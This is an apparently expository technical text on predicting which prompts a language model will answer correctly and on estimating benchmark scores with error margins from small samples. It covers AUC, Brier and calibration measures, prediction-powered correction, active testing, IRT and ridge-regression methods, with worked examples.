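The six predictions used earlier to explain AUC were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model got the prompts at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 right. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which average to a Brier score of 0.132. Halving all six predictions leaves the AUC at 0.89 but raises the Brier score to 0.225. The halved predictions therefore lose most of their advantage over always predicting 0.5, which would score 0.25.

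An assessor can even have a perfect AUC and a worse Brier score than a constant. Suppose a model gets five prompts right and five wrong, and compare four assessors:

| Prediction for the successes | Prediction for the failures | AUC | Brier score | Winkler's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.240 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.405 | −0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.99 |

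In the top row every success-failure pair is a tie. Ties count as half a correct pair, as in the formula in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), so the AUC is 0.5. The assessor in the third row ranks every success above every failure, but its predictions imply that the model will get about 6% of the prompts right, when it actually gets 50% right. Using the model only on prompts with a predicted chance of success above 50% would exclude every prompt.

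The last column is Winkler's score, a rescaled Brier score that Pacchiardi and colleagues use in *PredictaBoard*. Always predicting the model's average accuracy gives 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. When that accuracy is 50%, as here, Winkler's score is 1 − (Brier score / 0.25). Unlike the plain Brier score, it allows comparisons between models of different accuracy.

Calibration has its own measure, the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into groups of similar probability and compares each group's average prediction with the model's actual success rate:

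$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{success rate}_b - \text{average prediction}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of prompts in group $b$. Suppose an assessor predicts 0.8 for 60 prompts, of which the model passes 42, and 0.3 for 40 prompts, of which it passes 12. The success rates are 70% and 30%, so the gaps are 10 points and 0, and their average weighted by group size is 6 points. A low calibration error alone doesn't make an assessor useful, because an assessor that predicts the model's overall accuracy for every prompt has an error of zero.

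Language models fine-tuned as predictors can be well calibrated on familiar prompts without seeing any answers. In Xiao and colleagues' MMLU experiment, the calibration error for Llama 3.1 8B was 3.0 points when the predictor trained only on that model and 2.4 points when it trained on eight models.

Calibration suffers more than ranking when the prompts change. Xiao and colleagues tested a predictor that also reads the model's answers, training it on MMLU and testing it on TriviaQA. Its AUC was 0.896 and its calibration error was 10.5 points, compared with 0.895 and 2.3 points for a predictor trained on TriviaQA.

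If the predictions rank the prompts correctly, a curve that maps each prediction to the observed success rate can correct the probabilities. Xiao and colleagues fitted such a curve on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, and the error fell to 3.1 points. A correction based on 100 reference prompts would be much rougher. No such curve can fix a bad ranking, which is the larger problem for assessors that see only the prompt.

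### Choosing which prompts to accept

A user can set a threshold, run the model only on prompts whose predicted chance is above it, and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. Raising the threshold rejects more prompts and, if the assessor is any good, raises the accuracy on those that remain. For the six predictions above, the options are:

| Lowest accepted prediction | Prompts accepted | Share rejected | Accuracy on accepted prompts |
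|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 17% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 33% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 83% | 100% |

Plotting the last two columns gives an accuracy-rejection curve. The curve can dip when a higher threshold rejects a prompt that the model would have got right, as happens here when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

A single summary number is the largest share of prompts the user can accept without exceeding a chosen error rate. With a maximum error rate of 30%, the user can accept four of the six prompts, or 67%. With a maximum of 20%, the user can accept two, or 33%. PredictaBoard reports this share for error rates of 20%, 10% and 5%. The share is somewhat optimistic because it is calculated from known outcomes. In practice, the user has to choose the threshold on earlier prompts, and the error rate on later ones may be higher.

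The share also depends on the language model itself. A model that is right 85% of the time meets a 20% error tolerance on all prompts without an assessor. PredictaBoard deliberately scores each model together with its assessor. If it scored only the assessor, a model that always fails would rank first, because its results are perfectly predictable.

### The 492 pairs in PredictaBoard

For the first version of PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues used 41 language models: three 2024 versions of GPT-4o and 38 open models. They trained assessors for each model on part of MMLU-Pro, a collection of 11,383 multiple-choice questions. Combining four kinds of text features with three types of predictor gave twelve assessors per model, or 492 model-assessor pairs. All are specific assessors that use no reference prompts, so they show how well ordinary text features predict a model's results when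 plenty of its results are available for training.

The predictions for individual prompts were not very accurate. Most pairs did slightly better or slightly worse than guessing, and only a few were noticeably better, with AUCs near 0.7 and Winkler's scores near 0.15. No set of features was consistently the best. XGBoost had lower Winkler's scores than logistic regression, which suggests that XGBoost's probabilities were badly calibrated.

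The best pairs could accept a good share of the prompts at an error rate of 20%, but the share fell drastically at 10% and 5%. Below 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. A calculation shows why an AUC of 0.7 leads to such a steep drop. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, which was the accuracy of the best model in PredictaBoard, and the assessor's scores for successes and for failures follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.7 then gives:

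| Tolerated error rate | Share of prompts accepted |
|---|---|
| 20% | 82% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 5% | 3% |

The target in the first row is easy to reach because the model's error rate is already only 25%. To get from 25% to 5%, the assessor has to find a group of prompts with almost no failures, but with an AUC of 0.7, failures appear nearly everywhere in the ranking. An AUC of 0.7 is therefore poor for filtering out risky prompts, even though it is well above guessing.

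Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested the assessors, without retraining them, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 difficult reasoning problems. They left out GPT-4o because its results on these problems were not available. The shares of accepted prompts were lower than on MMLU-Pro, and the assessors' calibration in particular got worse. The best pairs were also different, so a good result on MMLU-Pro did not reliably indicate which assessor would do best on new prompts.

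MMLU-Pro may be a hard test for text features because it is a single benchmark with a uniform format. AUCs above 0.8 in other studies often come from collections of very different datasets, where just recognising the dataset helps a lot.

For one of the best pairs, GPT-4o with a logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings, Pacchiardi and colleagues examined the five failed prompts with the highest predicted chance of success and the five passed prompts with the lowest. GPT-4o's unexpected failures were on short questions, many of them apparently straightforward. The prompts it unexpectedly passed were very long and often about law or engineering. One was about a shop owner who carried his cash receipts into Canada without reporting them, and the assessor's predicted chance of a correct answer was 35%.

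Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the language model is at fault, since the assessor's estimates seem reasonable. Ten extreme cases are weak evidence for this. The same pattern would appear if the assessor relied too much on a question's length and subject and too little on what it asks.

### More recent models

Comparable tests on the models of 2026 are scarce. The closest is by Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, who asked 20 language models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they would be able to answer particular questions. For some of the older models, they then compared three ways of predicting which questions the model would get right:

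- a logistic regression on simple features of the question's text, such as its length and counts of certain words;
- the model's own yes-or-no judgement, averaged over 20 tries;
- the average judgement of all the models.

| Benchmark | Model predicted | Question text | Own judgement | All models' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.662 | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.634 | 0.630 | 0.742 |
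| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.635 | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.543 | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.564 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD, without the passages | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.536 | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD, without the passages | GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.731 | 0.751 |

These are AUCs. The text features are deliberately crude, so their column is closer to the minimum that text can achieve than to the maximum. Text features do best on LegalBench, perhaps because it combines many legal tasks with distinctive wording.

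The last column is more interesting for someone building an assessor, because other models' judgments of a question are available even without an answer key, and they predicted better than the text features in five of the seven rows. Adding them to the prompt features would take about 20 short model calls per prompt. On mathematics, however, reasoning models often solved the problem while judging whether they could, so asking them takes almost as much computation as running the prompt.

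These opinions are also least useful where predictions are most needed, on questions that some models pass and others fail. Moran and Whiting measured the correlation between the models' shared view of a question's difficulty and their actual results. On SQuAD it was 0.59 over all questions, but only 0.23 over questions that between 10% and 90% of the models passed and that between 10% and 90% said they could answer. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from questions that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails.

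An assessor's accuracy is hard to measure on very strong models because they fail so few prompts. A model that passes 97% of the 1,285 test prompts in HELM-Lite fails only about 39. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.75 then has a margin of error of about ±0.06, which is larger than many of the differences between methods. Tests on strong models therefore require harder prompts or many more of them.

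### Are the models inherently unpredictable?

Pacchiardi and colleagues offer two explanations for the low accuracy on new kinds of prompt in the 2024 study. The features may miss information that better ones might capture, or there may be a limit to how predictable current models are, because their answers are partly random.

Randomness certainly can impose such a limit. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on each of 500 prompts and a 50% chance on each of 500 others, and an assessor has all these chances exactly right. On average, the model passes 450 and 250 prompts and fails 50 and 250. That makes 700 successes and 300 failures, or 210,000 pairs:

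- In 450 × 250 = 112,500 pairs, the success comes from the easy half and the failure from the hard half, so the order is correct.
- In 250 × 50 = 12,500 pairs it is the other way round, so the order is wrong.
- In the remaining 85,000 pairs both prompts have the same prediction, so each pair counts as half.

The AUC is (112,500 + 42,500) / 210,000, or 0.74. No assessor can do better on average without information about how the random choices will turn out. This assessor's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a user with a 5% error tolerance could not rely on it for any prompt, because the language model fails 10% of the time even on the easy half of the prompts.

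The limit depends on how the chances are spread. All three models below have an accuracy of 70%:

| Chance on half the prompts | Chance on the other half | Highest possible AUC | Lowest possible Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.86 | 0.12 |

However, an AUC of 0.74 can also arise without randomness, so it is not evidence of such a limit. Suppose a collection has two datasets of equal size, and a model passes 90% of one and 50% of the other, always giving the same answers. An assessor that can identify only which dataset a prompt comes from predicts 0.9 for every prompt in the first and 0.5 for every prompt in the second. Its AUC is 0.74 on the whole collection but 0.5 within each dataset, and a better assessor could in principle reach 1.

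Running the model twice on the same prompts can tell these cases apart. A prompt with a chance $p$ of success gives different results in the two runs with probability $2p(1-p)$, and it adds at least $p(1-p)$ to the expected Brier score. Half the rate of disagreement between the runs therefore estimates the lowest Brier score any assessor can reach. The two runs would never disagree in the example with fixed answers. In the random example they would disagree on 34% of prompts, which gives the 0.17 in the table.

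The 2024 study did not estimate this limit, but it ran its own models at temperature zero, where little randomness remains, so random answers are probably not the main reason for its low AUCs. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still be hard to predict. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result, and a model may fail an easy question after passing a harder one of the same type. These irregularities are not random, and an assessor with better information could learn some of them.

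Shang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. Their method ranked a model's prompts well when they trained and tested it on the same kind of task, but its performance dropped towards guessing, as described earlier, when they trained it on another kind. The models, the test questions and any randomness in the answers were the same in both cases, so the drop must come from what the predictor learned, or failed to learn, from the other tasks.

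Better features can recover part of the lost accuracy. *Beyond Scores* describes each mathematics question by which of 35 abilities it requires, such as algebra or multi-step problem solving. A language model assigns the labels, and experts check a sample of them. The method estimates how strong each of 41 models is in each ability and predicts success from that, giving every new question the same neutral difficulty. When trained on one mathematics benchmark and tested on another, it reached average AUCs between 0.77 and 0.81, compared with averages above 0.81 within a single benchmark. The method had already used hundreds of these models' results, and moving between mathematics benchmarks is a smaller step than moving from mathematics to law. Still, the result shows that a description of the question can predict failures on an unfamiliar benchmark quite well.

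Overfitting is a separate cause of poor predictions, and PredictaBoard shows it most clearly. For models with low accuracy, no assessor had a Winkler's score above zero, so predicting the model's average would have been at least as good. The detailed OpenAI embeddings gave much worse scores than plain word counts for these models, but they did best for models with high accuracy.

Pacchiardi and colleagues take this as a sign that the weak models are intrinsically hard to predict. That may be true, since a weak model often has to guess between the options, and which guesses turn out right has little to do with the text. But randomness alone would only lower an assessor's score to zero, the score of a constant prediction. Scores far below zero mean that the assessor learned accidental patterns in the training results, and richer features gave it more such patterns to learn. Simpler features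 or a stronger penalty on large weights would probably have improved the predictions for these models, even if most of their failures remained unpredictable.

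## Turning predictions into a benchmark score with an error margin

An assessor predicts a model's chance of success on each prompt, but people who rank models need one score for the whole benchmark. Suppose someone runs a new model on 100 prompts chosen at random from a benchmark of 10,000, and it gets 68 right. This gives an estimated score of 68%. Averaging the assessor's predictions for all 10,000 prompts gives an estimate of 76%.

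### Averaging the predictions

The simplest method is to average the predicted chances over all the prompts, which gives 76%. A common variant uses the real marks on the 100 reference prompts and the predictions for the other 9,900. This changes the score little, because 99% of the marks are still predictions.

Averaging reduces errors that vary from prompt to prompt. If each prediction is 20 points too high or too low, independently and with equal probability, the average over 10,000 prompts is typically off by only 0.2 points. But if every prediction is also 6 points too high, the average is about 6 points too high, however many prompts there are. Such a shared error can easily occur with a new model. For example, an assessor may have learned that models which pass certain reference prompts do well everywhere, and then predict too high a score for a model whose developer trained it on prompts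 of that kind.

Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) warn in *CollabEval* that filling in missing marks with predictions can greatly reduce a score's random error while adding a large systematic error. The predictions alone don't reveal such a bias.

### Correcting the average with real answers

Comparing the real answers with the assessor's predictions for the same 100 prompts can reveal the bias. Suppose these predictions average 74%, but the model got 68% right. The predictions were then 6 points too high on the sample, and subtracting 6 points from 76% gives a corrected score of 70%.

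In general, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S} z_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S} p_i$$

where $S$ is the random sample of $n$ prompts, $N$ is the number of prompts in the benchmark, $z_i$ is the new model's mark on prompt $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted chance of a right answer. In the example, this is 68% + 76% − 74% = 70%.

One can also read the formula as correcting the observed score for the sample's difficulty. The assessor predicted 74% on the sampled prompts and 76% on the whole benchmark, so the sample was probably about 2 points harder. Adding 2 points to the observed 68% again gives 70%.

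The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible random samples equals the true score. On average, the mean prediction on the sample equals the mean prediction on the whole benchmark, so the last two terms cancel, leaving the ordinary sample average, which is unbiased. Even very inaccurate predictions don't bias the estimate, as long as they don't depend on the sampled answers, but they do make it less precise.

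Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, use the same estimate under the name augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW. The "propensity" is a prompt's chance of being in the sample, and inverse weighting gives more weight to answers on prompts that had a small chance. When every prompt has the same chance, the weights are equal. Their formula compares the sampled prompts with the unsampled ones:

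$$\hat y = \bar z_S + \frac{N-n}{N}\,\big(\bar p_U - \bar p_S\big)$$

Here $\bar z_S$ is the average mark on the sample, and $\bar p_S$ and $\bar p_U$ are the average predictions on the sampled and unsampled prompts. The average prediction over the whole benchmark is $\frac{n}{N}\bar p_S + \frac{N-n}{N}\bar p_U$. Subtracting $\bar p_S$ from this gives $\frac{N-n}{N}(\bar p_U - \bar p_S)$, so the two formulas are equivalent.

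### Why the sample has to be random

The correction assumes that the assessor's average error on the sample is close to its average error on the benchmark. Suppose half of the benchmark consists of legal questions, on which the predictions are 12 points too high, and the predictions for the other half are right on average. The overall bias is 6 points, and a random sample shows about the same bias because it contains roughly equal numbers of each kind. If only 10% of the chosen prompts are legal questions, the sample shows a bias of 1.2 points, and the corrected score is still 4.8 points too high.

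Reference prompts chosen by clustering or factor analysis therefore don't give an unbiased correction, but randomly chosen ones do, and they usually work about as well for the assessor. As with plain samples, however, if every new model uses the same random set, an unlucky draw affects all of their scores.

### Keeping the answers out of the predictions

The predictions for the sampled prompts also must not depend on the answers to those prompts. An assessor that is given the answers can reproduce them almost perfectly on the sample and still predict scores 6 points too high on the other prompts. The measured bias is then close to zero, so the correction leaves the overestimate almost unchanged.

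This is a problem for an assessor that uses reference prompts, because its inputs include the new model's results on them. When the target prompt is also a reference prompt, its similarity to itself is 1, so the product of that similarity and the model's result equals the answer, which the assessor can learn to copy.

One solution is to use 50 of the 100 prompts to describe the model and the other 50 to correct the score, but an average over 50 answers is less precise than one over 100. A better solution is to train two assessors, each with one half of the prompts as its reference set. Each assessor predicts the results for the whole benchmark and corrects its predictions with the other half of the prompts, and the final score is the average of the two corrected results. All 100 answers then contribute to both the predictions and the correction, but no answer is used to correct predictions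 it helped produce.

Zhang and colleagues use the same sampled answers to fit the predictor and to correct its estimate. For each new model, they fit a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, to predict the model's mark on a prompt from the past models' marks on the same prompt. If the regression has an unpenalized constant, as is usual, its errors on the sampled answers average exactly zero, so the corrected estimate is just the average of the predictions. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the constant has already shifted the predictions to match the sample's average. The other weights can still fit chance patterns in a small number of answers, though the penalty limits this.

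### Calculating the error margin

The differences between the real marks and the predictions also give an error margin:

1. For each sampled prompt, subtract the prediction from the mark.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of these differences.
3. Divide it by the square root of the number of sampled prompts to get the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the score.
4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% confidence interval.

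If the standard deviation in the example is 0.40, the standard error is 0.40/√100, or 4 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 62% to 78%. The plain average of the predictions has no comparable error margin, because its main error may be a bias that cannot be detected from the predictions alone.

### What the correction is worth

A plain random sample of 100 prompts from a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. With well-calibrated predictions, the corrected estimate reduces this to

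$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}}$$

where $v$ is the model's accuracy and $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictions and the actual marks. As *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out, $\rho^2$ is the share of the variation in the outcomes that the predictor explains. The correction removes that share from the variance, which is the standard error squared. Using $n$ answers with the correction is therefore as good as using $n/(1-\rho^2)$ answers without it.

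The table applies this to 100 answers from a benchmark of 10,000 prompts. It is a worked calculation, not a published result. The conversion between AUC and correlation assumes that the assessor's scores for successes and for failures are each normally distributed, with equal spread.

| AUC | Correlation | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Equivalent number of plain answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
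| 0.50 | 0 | 4.6 | ±9.0 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 0.32 | 4.3 | ±8.5 | 111 |
| 0.81 | 0.50 | 4.0 | ±7.8 | 133 |
| 0.93 | 0.70 | 3.3 | ±6.4 | 196 |

The gains are small for assessors that rely on text. Text features achieved an AUC of about 0.7 at best on MMLU-Pro, which saves the evaluator only 11 runs of the new model. Even with an AUC of 0.84, the average for demand ratings on familiar tasks, 100 answers are only as informative as about 142 without an assessor. The assessor needs an AUC of about 0.93 to make them as informative as 200.

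Predictions that vary too much can make the corrected estimate less precise than the plain average. With a correlation of 0.32, for example, it is slightly less precise if half of the predictions are 0.4 and half are 1.0. Multiplying both prediction averages in the formula by a factor $\lambda$, equal to the covariance of the predictions and the marks divided by the variance of the predictions, prevents this. For calibrated predictions $\lambda$ is 1, and for useless ones it is 0, which leaves only the sample average.

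In practice, one has to estimate $\lambda$ from the sample, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the corrected estimate is always worse than the plain average if the correlation is zero. With any other correlation, it is better only above a minimum sample size. By a standard formula for normally distributed data, the correlation has to be above about 0.14 with 50 answers and 0.10 with 100. An assessor with an AUC of 0.7 exceeds both thresholds, but one barely better than guessing may not.

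### Better predictions from past models' results

When past models have answered every prompt in the benchmark, their results usually predict a new model's marks better than the text does. CollabEval, from researchers at Google, combines such predictions with the correction. It fills the gaps in the response table by matrix completion, which approximates a new model's row as a weighted mixture of other rows. A new model might resemble one past model on mathematics and another on creative writing, and matrix completion can capture both similarities.

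CollabEval divides the sampled prompts into groups so that no answer is used to predict itself. It hides one group at a time, fills in the matrix without those answers, and uses the result to predict them. For prompts the new model has not run on, it averages the predictions from all rounds. It then applies the corrected estimate, scaled by $\lambda$.

Fisch and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks covering instruction-following, exam questions, answers supported by evidence, translation into 55 languages, and software repair. Their 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. When they averaged the filled-in matrix without the correction, the intervals missed the 90% target, and the scores were sometimes less accurate than those from a plain sample.

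With small samples, CollabEval's intervals were on average over 20% narrower than those from a plain sample. A plain sample would need about 56% more answers to achieve a 20% reduction. On the benchmark of evidence-supported answers, the intervals were more than 30% narrower. But the advantage was largest when the new model had answered 10% to 20% of the prompts, or 1,000 to 2,000 prompts in a benchmark of 10,000. CollabEval has to learn from these answers how the new model relates to the past ones, so its results are weaker evidence of what can be achieved with 100 answers.

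The choice of past models made some difference. At a fixed sample size, choosing them at random worked best and choosing the weakest worked worst, but even the weakest models improved on the plain average.

CollabEval doesn't use the text of the prompts. But the correction works with any predictor, so one could replace the matrix completion with an assessor or add prompt features to the matrix completion's inputs.

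### Comparing two new models

Choosing between two models requires estimating the difference between their scores, and both should normally be run on the same random prompts. A hard sample lowers both scores, so much of the sampling error cancels in the difference. Suppose both models have an accuracy of 70% and their marks on each prompt have a correlation of 0.4. The standard error of the difference is 6.5 percentage points if each model is run on a separate sample of 100 prompts, and 5.0 if both are run on the same 100.

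Fisch and colleagues found the same pattern. Giving two new models the same prompts greatly improved comparisons between them, and CollabEval made the intervals narrower still. Sharing prompts made no difference when estimating a single model's score. It also made no difference when comparing a new model with a past one, because the past model has already answered every prompt.

### Sampling uncertain prompts more often

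The sample has to be random, but some prompts can have a higher chance of selection than others. Suppose a model passes 95% of one half of a benchmark and 45% of the other, for an overall accuracy of 70%. Most answers from the easy half are predictable, so it makes sense to draw only 30 of the 100 prompts from it and 70 from the harder half. The plain average would then be about 60%, because hard prompts are overrepresented. Weighting the two halves equally brings the estimate back to about 70%. Its standard error is 3.6 points, compared with 4.6 for the plain average of 100 prompts drawn with equal probability. That plain average would need about 164 prompts to be as precise. If the equal-probability sample were also weighted by half, its 100 answers would be as precise as about 142 unweighted ones.

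Active testing applies this idea prompt by prompt. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a second language model, called a surrogate, to estimate which prompts will be most informative. They give these prompts a higher chance of selection and then weight the results so that the estimate stays unbiased. The weight of the $m$-th prompt drawn is

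$$w_m = 1 + \frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the chance with which that prompt was drawn from those remaining. If all the remaining prompts have the same chance, $w_m$ is 1. If a prompt drawn early had three times that chance, its weight is about one third.

Berrada and colleagues tested the method on text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The models were two sizes of Llama 2 and a small Gemma model, all now old. They estimated log loss instead of accuracy. The error in these estimates was typically 25% to 50% lower than with even sampling. A surrogate with a tenth as many parameters as the model being tested worked well.

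Active testing usually saves human labelling but not model runs, because it runs the new model on every prompt before choosing which answers people should check. Berrada and colleagues also tried a version that chooses prompts using the surrogate's predictions and the known correct answers, so the new model runs only on the chosen prompts. This version, the relevant one for an existing benchmark, did better than uniform sampling on three datasets and about as well on the fourth.

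They also tested a method that estimates the score entirely from the surrogate's predictions, much like the plain route. It did well on one dataset but was considerably less accurate than the weighted sample on the others. A crude surrogate does little harm if it is used only to choose which prompts to sample, because the weights compensate for those choices.

Wrong labels caused the clearest failure. When a strong surrogate guided the sampling on the film reviews, it kept selecting reviews whose labels differed from its predictions. Berrada and colleagues looked at 45 reviews on which the tested model had an especially high loss and found that 75% had the wrong label. Removing the suspicious reviews solved the problem. Errors in a benchmark's answer key could distort an assessor-guided sample in the same way.

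Ling and colleagues' survey lists several other recent methods that combine prediction with correction. One of them, FAQ-PAI, chooses prompts adaptively, based on how uncertain its predictions are.

### tinyBenchmarks

Several older and simpler methods estimate the benchmark score directly from past models' results, without using the prompts' text, but they don't guarantee an unbiased estimate. The best known, *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), selects prompts by clustering their IRT parameters and then makes two estimates of the new model's score.

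The first is a weighted average of the real answers, in which each selected prompt counts in proportion to the size of its cluster. The other, called p-IRT, uses the real marks where they exist and multidimensional IRT predictions everywhere else. It has little random error, but if the IRT model is wrong, its bias doesn't disappear as the sample grows. The final estimate, gp-IRT, combines the two:

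$$\hat y_{\text{gp-IRT}} = \lambda\,\hat y_{\text{answers}} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat y_{\text{p-IRT}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{b^2}{\sigma^2/n + b^2}$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is the weight of the real answers, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the marks and $b$ is the estimated bias of the IRT predictions. With 100 random prompts and a variance of 0.2, the real answers get a weight of 17% if the bias is 2 points and 56% if it is 5 points.

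Maia Polo and colleagues estimate $b$ by fitting the IRT model on some of the past language models and testing it on the rest. The weight is therefore right only if the predictions are about as biased for the new model as for past ones. The corrected estimate measures the bias on the new model itself, but imprecisely, because it uses only 100 answers.

On MMLU, with 395 models in the data, gp-IRT estimated scores from 100 of 14,000 prompts with an average error of about 2 points. When the test models were chosen at random, the error was below 4 points for all but one, a very weak model. These errors are much smaller than the 4.6-point standard error of a plain sample because the method uses data from about 300 past models to relate the chosen prompts to the full score. Encouragingly, accuracy was similar in a separate test on more recent models, but the models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard,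 which includes many near-copies.

### Regression on the reference marks

An even simpler method skips predictions for individual prompts altogether. One runs the new model on a random set of reference prompts and predicts its score as

$$\hat y = w_0 + \sum_k w_k z_k$$

where $z_k$ is its mark on reference prompt $k$. Ridge regression chooses the weights $w_k$ that best reproduce the past models' known scores. Its penalty on large weights is essential here, because there are often more weights than past models.

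Bowyer and colleagues improve on this in two ways. They choose reference prompts by "minimum redundancy maximum relevance" (mRMR), which uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The method first selects the prompt whose marks have the highest mutual information with the models' overall scores. Then, at each step, it divides each remaining prompt's mutual information with the overall scores by its average mutual information with the prompts already chosen, and adds the prompt with the highest ratio.

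In the invented table, P3 and P5 have identical columns and a mutual information of 0.92 bits, while P2 and P3 have only 0.25 bits. After choosing P3, the method would therefore tend to add P2 before P5.

Bowyer and colleagues also replace ordinary ridge regression with kernel ridge regression, which can give weight to pairs of prompts as well as single ones. Passing both prompts in a pair may be stronger evidence of a high score than the two passes counted separately. The method accounts for all the pairs without listing them, because it works from the similarity between models. The similarity of models $i$ and $j$ is $(x_i \cdot x_j + 1)^2$, where $x_i$ is the list of model $i$'s marks. For marks of 0 and 1, $x_i \cdot x_j$ is the number of reference prompts that both models passed.

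They tested this on 13 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, using 5% to 15% of the prompts. With 30 or 50 past models, the method had lower errors and more accurate rankings than clustering, gp-IRT and ordinary ridge regression. With 15 past models, there was too little data to identify the informative prompts, and gp-IRT had lower errors. Adding kernel ridge regression to the older clustering methods also made them more accurate.

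Pairs of prompts didn't help for benchmarks with continuous scores, such as the quality of a summary. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that a continuous score already provides the finer information that right-or-wrong scores provide only when combined.

The method tends to overestimate the scores of the weakest models and underestimate those of the strongest. This is common in regression, which pulls uncertain predictions towards the average of the past models. The bias is small in the middle of the range, where most models are, but it matters for a model at the top of a leaderboard.

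### A comparison of eleven methods

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results from at least 84 models. They randomly assigned 75% of the models to be past models and 25% to be new ones, and repeated this 100 times. In the main test, each method could use a new model's results on only 50 prompts. Because the split was random, the new models resembled the past ones. When the new models were stronger than all the past ones, most methods did worse than a plain sample.

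The table shows the average error in percentage points and how much each method reduced the error of a plain sample with 50 prompts. The reductions were calculated on each benchmark and then averaged, so they don't exactly match the average errors.

| Method | 50 prompts | 100 prompts | 200 prompts | Change in error at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | – |
| Random set with ridge regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | −37.2% |
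| Best of 10,000 random sets with ridge regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | −42.1% |
| Prompts and regression optimized together | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | −36.1% |
| Lasso (regression with few non-zero weights) | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | −22.0% |
| Matrix completion | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | −21.4% |
| Corrected estimate (AIPW) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | −30.4% |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | +4.4% |
| Anchor Points with regression | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 | −21.1% |
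| p-IRT | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 | −25.0% |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | −29.9% |

Learning from past models matters much more than choosing the prompts carefully. Ridge regression on a random set of prompts reduced the error by 37%, and searching through 10,000 random sets increased the reduction to only 42%. The weighted version of Anchor Points, which selects representative prompts but doesn't fit a regression, was slightly worse than a plain sample.

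With 50 prompts, the corrected estimate and gp-IRT were almost equally accurate, but the corrected estimate stays unbiased even if the new model doesn't resemble the past ones. Reducing the error by 30% is roughly equivalent to doubling the number of plain answers, and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between predictions and marks. A text-based assessor with an AUC of 0.7 would reduce the error by only about 5%. Past results on the same prompts are much more useful for estimating a score than their text.

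A plain sample with twice as many prompts is a strong and simple alternative to the other methods, but it is not always better. Zhang and colleagues write that it outperforms every other method, but their own averages don't show this. A plain sample of 100 prompts had an error of 3.3 points, while ridge regression with 50 prompts had an error of 2.9. When the plain sample had 200 prompts and the other methods had 100, the best of those methods were about equal to the plain sample. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, the corrected estimate with 50 images also had a lower average error than a plain sample of 100.

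Ridge regression is more accurate than the corrected estimate in this test because it uses relationships learned from dozens of similar models. The corrected estimate relies on a bias calculated from 50 answers, which adds random error. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that the corrected estimate was less accurate than their regression when new models resembled past ones.

### How far to trust the IRT estimates

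IRT did well in the comparison, especially with 200 prompts, but its estimates depend on having enough varied past models. IRT software was developed for human exams, which normally have many test-takers and relatively few questions, whereas a response table for language models has few models and many prompts. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated tables based on six benchmarks under 18,000 conditions and compared four ways of fitting IRT models. The traditional methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and prompt parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. The second condition is common because real collections often have clusters of similar models.

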